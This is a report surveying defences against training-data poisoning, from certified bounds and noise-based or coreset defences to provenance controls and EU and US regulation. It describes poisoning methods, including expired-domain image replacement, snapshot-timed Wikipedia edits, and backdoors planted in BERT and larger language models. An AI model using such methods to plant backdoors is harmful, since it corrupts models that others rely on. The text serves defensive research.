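*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a guarantee for a developer who removes outliers and then trains a single linear model. The guarantee limits the model's average loss but doesn't protect any particular prediction, so it applies to indiscriminate attacks.

Suppose an attacker adds poison equal to a share ε of the clean data, and the filter lets through only examples in a certain region. The developer trains the model with the lowest total loss on everything that passes. Now take any other model, θ. The developer's model cannot have a higher total loss than θ, or training would have chosen θ. Its loss on the clean examples cannot exceed its total loss either, because losses are never negative. And the worst an attacker can do to θ is to put all the poison at the permitted point where θ has its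 highest loss. Therefore

clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ in the permitted region

where the clean losses are averages. If θ has a clean loss of 0.04 and a highest permitted loss of 2, then 3% poison can raise the trained model's clean loss to at most 0.04 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.10. The researchers used a loss that is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the model would misclassify at most 10% of the clean data.

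The inequality holds for every θ, so the developer can search for the one that gives the lowest limit. The search alternates between finding the worst permitted point for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce its loss there. The points it finds also make up an attack, so the developer gets both an upper limit on the damage and an example of how much damage is possible, and the two are often close.

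The certificate assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to predict loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that strongly affect the model. The calculation also starts from clean data, so a developer who has only a suspicious dataset cannot apply it directly.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter that knows the true average of each class and combines the centre and slab scores. Even with 30% poison, they could guarantee an error of at most 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% on photos of dogs and fish, and their attacks never pushed either error above 4%. But on IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

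A real filter must estimate the averages from poisoned data. The guarantees for the two image datasets still held with up to 5% poison, but at 30%, the attacker shifted the averages and raised the error on handwritten digits to 40%. Koh and colleagues later left open whether the method could certify other filters, such as the one based on loss.

### Datasets that are hard to poison

The same filter protected the digits and failed on the film reviews, so some of the protection must come from the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that linear models trained on some datasets resist the best known attacks without any defence. They worked out the optimal attack on classes with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They proved that a linear model is robust if the classes are far apart, each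 class varies little, and the set of permitted poisoned points is small.

A made-up example with one feature shows why. Two classes have 1,000 examples each, and the model assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. The first class is centred on 0, and the second on either 10 or 2. An attacker adds 60 examples (3%) labelled as the second class and places them on the far side of the first class, at either −20 or −100. This pulls the second class's average towards the first class's average, or past it.

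| Centre of second class | Standard deviation of each class | Error without poison | Error with poison at −20 | Error with poison at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 4.8% | 5.4% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 51.5% |

In the first row, poison at −20 moves the boundary from 5 to about 4.2, but almost no clean examples lie between those points. In the last row, the classes overlap, so moving the boundary at all misclassifies many examples. How far away the poison can be placed matters in every row, so a filter that only limits distance can still be useful.

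This is the best theoretical argument that data quality itself makes a model robust. When Ng's factory inspectors agree on what counts as "chipped", each class becomes more consistent and easier to separate from the others. Dropping useless features could also limit what an attacker can do, since Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the film-review data's vulnerability partly to its many irrelevant features.

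It is less clear how far a developer can widen the gap between classes. Handwritten 1s and 7s are naturally easy to tell apart, but positive and negative film reviews share most of their words, and cleaning the data won't make them as easy to separate. The theorem also covers only linear models and indiscriminate attacks. A backdoor trigger can be a feature that clean examples don't use, so a model may learn it even when the gap between classes is wide.

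### Using noise to spoil small changes

Many clean-label attacks depend on small, precise changes to pixels. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) disrupt these changes by adding random noise to every training image and then removing it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). They train a classifier on the restored images. To certify the defense, they repeat this process many times with new noise and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote.

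If nearly all the classifiers agree despite large random changes to the training data, a much smaller deliberate change cannot overturn the majority. The vote survives any change to the training images whose total size is below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise level, p is a cautious estimate of the share of classifiers that choose the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The proof also requires the diffusion model to be independent of the poisoned data.

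This guarantee is far too small for the attacks that Hong and colleagues tested, which could change each of 500 images by 3.5 or more. The certificate also required 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, which took 1.7 days of processor time, and their accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. The certificate does not cover backdoors, because a backdoor attacker also changes the test image.

In practice, noise stopped attacks well beyond the guarantee, even with only a few classifiers. Hong and colleagues suggest that either the defence is stronger than the proof shows or current attacks are weak. When they retrained only part of an existing network, the success of one attack fell from 100% to zero and accuracy dropped by 0.2 points. Accuracy fell further when they trained from scratch. Light denoising cut the success of gradient matching, a clean-label targeted attack, from 65% to 9%,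 but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. Stronger denoising reduced success to 3% and accuracy to 71.9%. The "negligible drop" in accuracy they report in their abstract therefore applies only to partial retraining.

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, tried to avoid this loss by adding noise where it does least harm. After five epochs of normal training, their method searches for a pattern of noise for each image that minimises

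change in the model's prediction − λ × size of the noise

where λ sets how much the method favours larger noise. It adds this "friendly" noise to the image for the rest of training, along with fresh random noise at every step. The friendly part changes the regions where the model is least sensitive, and the random part makes the final image hard for an attacker to predict.

Liu and colleagues tested this claim with an attacker who prepared for both kinds of noise. A hidden-trigger backdoor called Sleeper Agent succeeded 83.5% of the time without a defence and 21.5% with Friendly Noise. The adapted version succeeded 30.5% of the time. Because the results lie within the margin of error, they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed. But that margin is about nine points either way, so the test is too small to rule out that adapting the attack made it more successful.

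### Choosing examples during training

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, remove examples during training. They found that when a model was trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisoned images in a gradient-matching attack made it succeed. An effective poison has to push the model in the same direction as the attacker's target would if it were falsely labeled, so its gradient moves away from those of the rest of its class. The effective poisons start from different pictures and their gradients move along different paths, so each one is isolated early in training.

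The EPIC method trains the model normally for at least 10 epochs, then checks for isolated examples at regular intervals. It computes a shortened gradient for every example and picks 10% to 30% of each class as central examples, called medoids. It then assigns every example to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no other examples assigned to it. In a full training run of 200 epochs with the 10% setting, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 2.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5% and increased training time from 1 hour 18 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes.

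EPIC's theorem shows that training will progress much as it would on the full data, but it does not prove that an attack will fail. Poison whose gradients formed a group could escape EPIC, much as grouped poison escaped the nearest-neighbour filters of Koh and colleagues. Yang and colleagues argue that such poison would be hard to make, and they leave one way of making it, choosing better starting images, for future work.

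Liu and colleagues compared several defences on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 500 altered images. Differential privacy limits each example's influence by capping its gradient and adding noise to the updates. Adversarial poisoning creates new poison during training and teaches the model to resist it.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% | Not given |
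| Activation clustering | 45% | 87.7% | 1 h 1 min |
| Differential privacy | 5% | 75.7% | 38 min |
| Adversarial poisoning, strongest setting | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| EPIC, 10% setting | 0% | 90.0% | 48 min |
| Friendly Noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

A result of 0% in only 20 attacks could still occur if the true success rate were 10%. Hong and colleagues later found attack success rates of 8% for Friendly Noise and 9% for their own denoising against the same kind of attack. Friendly Noise was slightly more accurate, at 87.6% compared with 86.5%. It was much weaker when the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network. One attack still succeeded 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 79.4%.

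Friendly Noise targets small changes to pixels and correct labels. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, address backdoors more broadly, including those with visible triggers and false labels. Their method trains the final model on a coreset, a smaller subset that should teach the same task. It prefers examples that leave the model uncertain, which backdoored examples rarely do for long. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

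H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, an even split gives 0.69, and probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06.

One measurement is unreliable because the model's uncertainty about clean examples also falls as training continues. After 10 warm-up epochs, which determine the size of the coreset, the method therefore averages each example's entropy over 40 epochs. In each of these, it also trains the model on the uncertain examples with softened labels, so that the model partly forgets them. With ten classes, the correct class gets a target of 19% and each of the others 9%. This keeps the model uncertain about clean examples and widens the entropy gap between them and the poison. Finally, the method trains a new model from scratch on the examples with the highest average entropy.

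Zhao and Wressnegger tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 5% of the data. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Defence | Average accuracy | Average attack success | Worst attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 95–100% | Near 100% |
| V&B | 93.9% | 21.5% | 96.0% |
| Harvey | 93.7% | 15.3% | 75.4% |
| Coreset selection | 94.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% |

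The two older methods in the table also separate clean from poisoned data during training, and each failed badly against at least one attack. The coreset contained about 55% of the images, and at most 0.54% of it was poison. Because the final model trained on fewer images, the whole process took about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and 25% longer on Tiny ImageNet. On clean data, the process did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by about one point on Tiny ImageNet.

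These results are strong, but the method has no proof, and it depends on the model learning the trigger quickly. At a poison rate of 1%, the model took longer to learn the trigger and a few more poisoned images could end up in the coreset, though attack success stayed below 5%. The method might do much worse at the tiny rates that can poison a language model. Like a filter that removes low-loss examples, it may also keep some accidental errors in the data.

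### How far these methods reach for language models

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested their method on text, using versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. A backdoor triggered by a rare word still worked 4.9% of the time, and one triggered by sentence structure worked 12.7% of the time. These models are tiny by current standards, and the task has only two answers.

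Several of the methods would need substantial changes to work in pretraining. EPIC and coreset selection depend on repeated passes over the same examples, whereas a language model often sees each document only once or a few times. Friendly Noise makes small changes to pixels, but words can't be changed by small amounts. The closest equivalent for text is to have another model rewrite it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting destroyed most exact triggers but left most planted claims in place.

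Voting could work in principle, but each model would have to be much smaller. For the guarantee to hold against the 250 planted documents of Souly and colleagues, a developer would need at least 500 models that all gave the same answer. The largest training set in that study had 260 billion tokens, so each model would get about 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the model trained on the full set had 13 billion.

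Fine-tuning looks more promising, because a pretrained model needs few examples to learn a new task. To withstand 90 planted examples, about the most it took to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo in tests by Souly and colleagues, a developer would need at least 180 fine-tuned copies. Splitting a dataset of 10,000 examples among them would give each copy about 55. That might be enough for sorting emails, but when the task calls for long answers, the copies' answers would rarely match word for word, so the developer would need another way to count votes. The guarantee would also cover only the fine-tuning data, not poison already in the pretrained model.

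A developer could give up the guarantee and split the pretraining data ten ways. Each model would then see about 25 of an attacker's 250 documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. If the hash function is secret and the required count stays the same, the attacker would have to plant about 2,500 documents to get 250 into every part. A filter with 90% recall would impose the same tenfold increase, but splitting the data doesn't require the developer to recognise any poisoned documents. However, each model would learn from only a tenth of the text, and the developer would have to run ten models for every answer.

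## Controlling where data comes from

Splitting the data forces an attacker to plant more documents. A developer can also make each document harder to plant by controlling which sources the data comes from and who can change it on the way. This depends on provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. A filter that checks content would treat two identical emails the same way, but a provenance check could accept the one from a company's own archive and reject the one from a stranger.

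Provenance is most useful when poisoned data looks like clean data. For example, blocking a single site would have removed every Poison Fountain document that Zhang and colleagues found in web archives, however ordinary it looked.

### Links to pages that have changed hands

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the pictures themselves. Users then run a program that downloads the pictures, sometimes years after publication.

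Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that pictures may change between the time a dataset is published and the time someone downloads them. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new pictures from the old addresses. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different data. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, for $60. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M.

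The table shows what an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The last column multiplies the share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share $1,000 could buy | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | 200,000 |
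| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, long enough for some domains to expire.

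An attacker who buys a domain can change the pictures but not the captions. To test whether an attack can work under this limit, Carlini and colleagues chose captions in LAION-400M whose pictures were on domains available for $1,000 in total. They replaced the pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model that matches images with text. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack, meant to make an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

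They also bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. One domain in CC-3M fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only serving advertisements.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots, which are complete copies that Wikipedia publishes regularly. For the English edition, copying starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied.

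The program copies Wikipedia articles in a known order and at a steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes the start time. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker could edit the article just before then and hope that nobody noticed before the program copied it. The researchers call this frontrunning poisoning. About 32% of the edits that volunteers eventually reverted stayed up for more than an hour.

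Without making any edits themselves, the researchers used records of past snapshots and reversions to estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. This figure is better read as the chance that a single edit gets through than as the share of Wikipedia's articles an attacker could poison, which is how the researchers describe it. To poison that share, an attacker would have to edit every article, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before that. In other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

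### Checking that files have not changed

A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The publisher computes the code H(x) for each picture x when collecting it and adds the code to the list. The user's program computes H(x′) for the picture it receives and keeps the picture only if

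H(x′) = H(x)

This check catches every replaced picture, however natural it looks. Unlike with an outlier filter, an adaptive attacker gains nothing from knowing the rule.

The check also rejects harmless changes, because resizing a picture or saving it in another format is enough to change its hash. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of the 3.3 million CC-3M images as they were in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving pictures, although the researchers had found no attack on this dataset. Measured as a filter, it has 100% recall against replaced pictures and a false positive rate of about 62%.

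A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a picture is only resized or compressed, so using one would save many of these images. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released later still had no hashes.

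### Making snapshots harder to time

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to strike. If copying takes T hours and volunteers need Δ hours to undo a bad edit, the share of articles protected from a randomly timed edit is

1 − Δ/T

With an average Δ of 2.5 hours and a T of 24 hours, this is about 90%. But Δ varies widely. Volunteers revert half of bad edits within five minutes, while a tenth stay up for more than a day. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch, or by using several accounts to restore a reverted edit.

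Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. An attacker would then need five times as many edits to get the same number through. The delay does little harm, since a language model's developer can usually wait a day. Having enough moderators is harder, especially in smaller languages, and they still have to recognise a bad edit.

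A general web crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for consensus instead, for example by accepting a caption for a picture only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard genuine material that appears only once. It would also be awkward to combine with deduplication, which removes the copies that the rule relies on as evidence.

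### Signed records and access control

Once the data arrives, the developer has to protect it from tampering in storage. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping the data's history in a signed, append-only database. Users can add entries to an append-only database but cannot alter or erase old ones. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a particular version of a file.

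Under this system, anyone who revises the data signs the revision. If an engineer permanently crops an image, the new version becomes a separate entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database. Access controls limit who can add or change data.

These measures make it much harder for an intruder to alter stored data unnoticed, but the developer has to keep old versions, guard the keys and accept slower corrections. The agencies also acknowledge that developers sometimes need to delete old material, which is hard to do with an append-only record.

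All of this assumes an honest publisher. A dishonest publisher, or an attacker who has taken over the publisher's systems, could give different users different lists of links, each with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of the links, captions and hashes, so that users could compare what they received.

### Poison with a valid record

Suppose five employees each supply and sign 200 of the 1,000 emails in the made-up spam-filter training set. One of them takes a bribe and includes the 20 poisoned emails about tenders. This employee has permission to add data, the signatures are genuine and the hashes match, so the poisoned emails pass every check.

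If someone discovers the attack and traces one poisoned email to this employee, the developer can use the record to remove everything the employee supplied. That eliminates all 20 poisoned emails, along with 180 good ones. The data filter in the earlier example caught only 15 of the 20 poisoned emails, but it removed just 35 good ones. The record also helps when an audit of the finished model suggests an attack but doesn't show which examples to remove.

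Provenance checks also fail if an attacker poisons the source before anyone records it. If someone plants a false comment on a travel blog and a crawler then saves the page, the hash will match the poisoned page and guarantee that every user receives the comment. For COYO-700M, hashes computed when the publishers first collected the pictures would have exposed later replacements, but hashes computed from a fresh download on release day could have certified any replacements made before then.

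The real attacks on Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal also came through ordinary channels. Microsoft already knew that the tweets that corrupted Tay came from Twitter users, so an accurate record of their source would have added nothing. To prevent such attacks, a developer has to refuse data from people it has no reason to trust. This is easy for a factory that photographs its own products, but not for a developer that needs trillions of words from the web. Usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model, according to NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025).

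### Quality and security in European law

Data from a trustworthy source can still be full of mistakes, and an attacker can publish a well-written page. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for data errors and data poisoning in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The table quotes the official texts from the European Commission's *Article 10* and *Article 15*.

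| Provision | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(3) | Data quality | Datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| Article 15(4) | Errors during use | Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" |
| Article 15(5) | Security | Protection must include, where appropriate, measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" |

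Article 10 covers most of what data-centric AI recommends. Developers must manage how they collect, label, clean and update data, and must look for biases and gaps. The words "to the best extent possible" are important because even well-known test sets contain wrong labels, but the Commission's short summary leaves them out. Article 10 also requires some attention to provenance, since it covers "the origin of data". But it does not mention poisoning, and a developer could document the origin of every file without checking whether anyone had tampered with it.

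Article 15(5) requires developers to take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, so good data under Article 10 is not enough for compliance. But Article 15 does not specify a method or an acceptable attack success rate. Its general security duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", so on a narrow reading it might not cover the bribed employee, who was authorised to add data, although the clause on poisoning has no such limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which deals with general-purpose models.

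Neither article's duties apply to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that both dates are fixed, so the rules will apply then even if the technical standards meant to help companies comply are not ready.

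### Official advice in the United States

NIST's taxonomy, a reference work rather than a regulation, treats data cleaning as one of several security measures. For targeted attacks, which NIST calls "notoriously challenging to defend against", it suggests access controls, data sanitization and validation, and proof of the data's origin and integrity. It also suggests that developers add such proof to datasets after sanitizing them. The order matters because signing uncleaned data would preserve any poison in it. For data from the web, NIST recommends checking published hashes as a "basic integrity check" and warns that poison in a large training set may be very difficult to detect.

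The joint guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI is also advisory, and it separates quality from security less clearly. Its chapter on maliciously modified data also covers accidental duplicates, missing descriptions and statistical bias. Under "data quality control", it recommends detecting poisoned samples through "integrity checks, statistical deviation, or pattern recognition". An integrity check can prove that a file has changed, but the other two methods work only if the poisoned samples look unusual.

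Some of the advice is doubtful for this reason. The agencies recommend anomaly detection without mentioning that attackers can design poison to pass it, as Koh and colleagues showed. They also suggest adding clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. They advise operators to watch for sudden, dramatic shifts in performance to tell attacks from natural changes in the data over time, but a backdoor may cause no visible shift until someone uses the trigger.

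The agencies' advice on provenance is better supported, because it does not require anyone to recognise poison by its appearance. They acknowledge that a signed label describing a file's origin does not show that the content is true, and that filtering web-scale data remains "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". They advise those that use someone else's model to ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data, though such a certificate cannot cover undiscovered poison.
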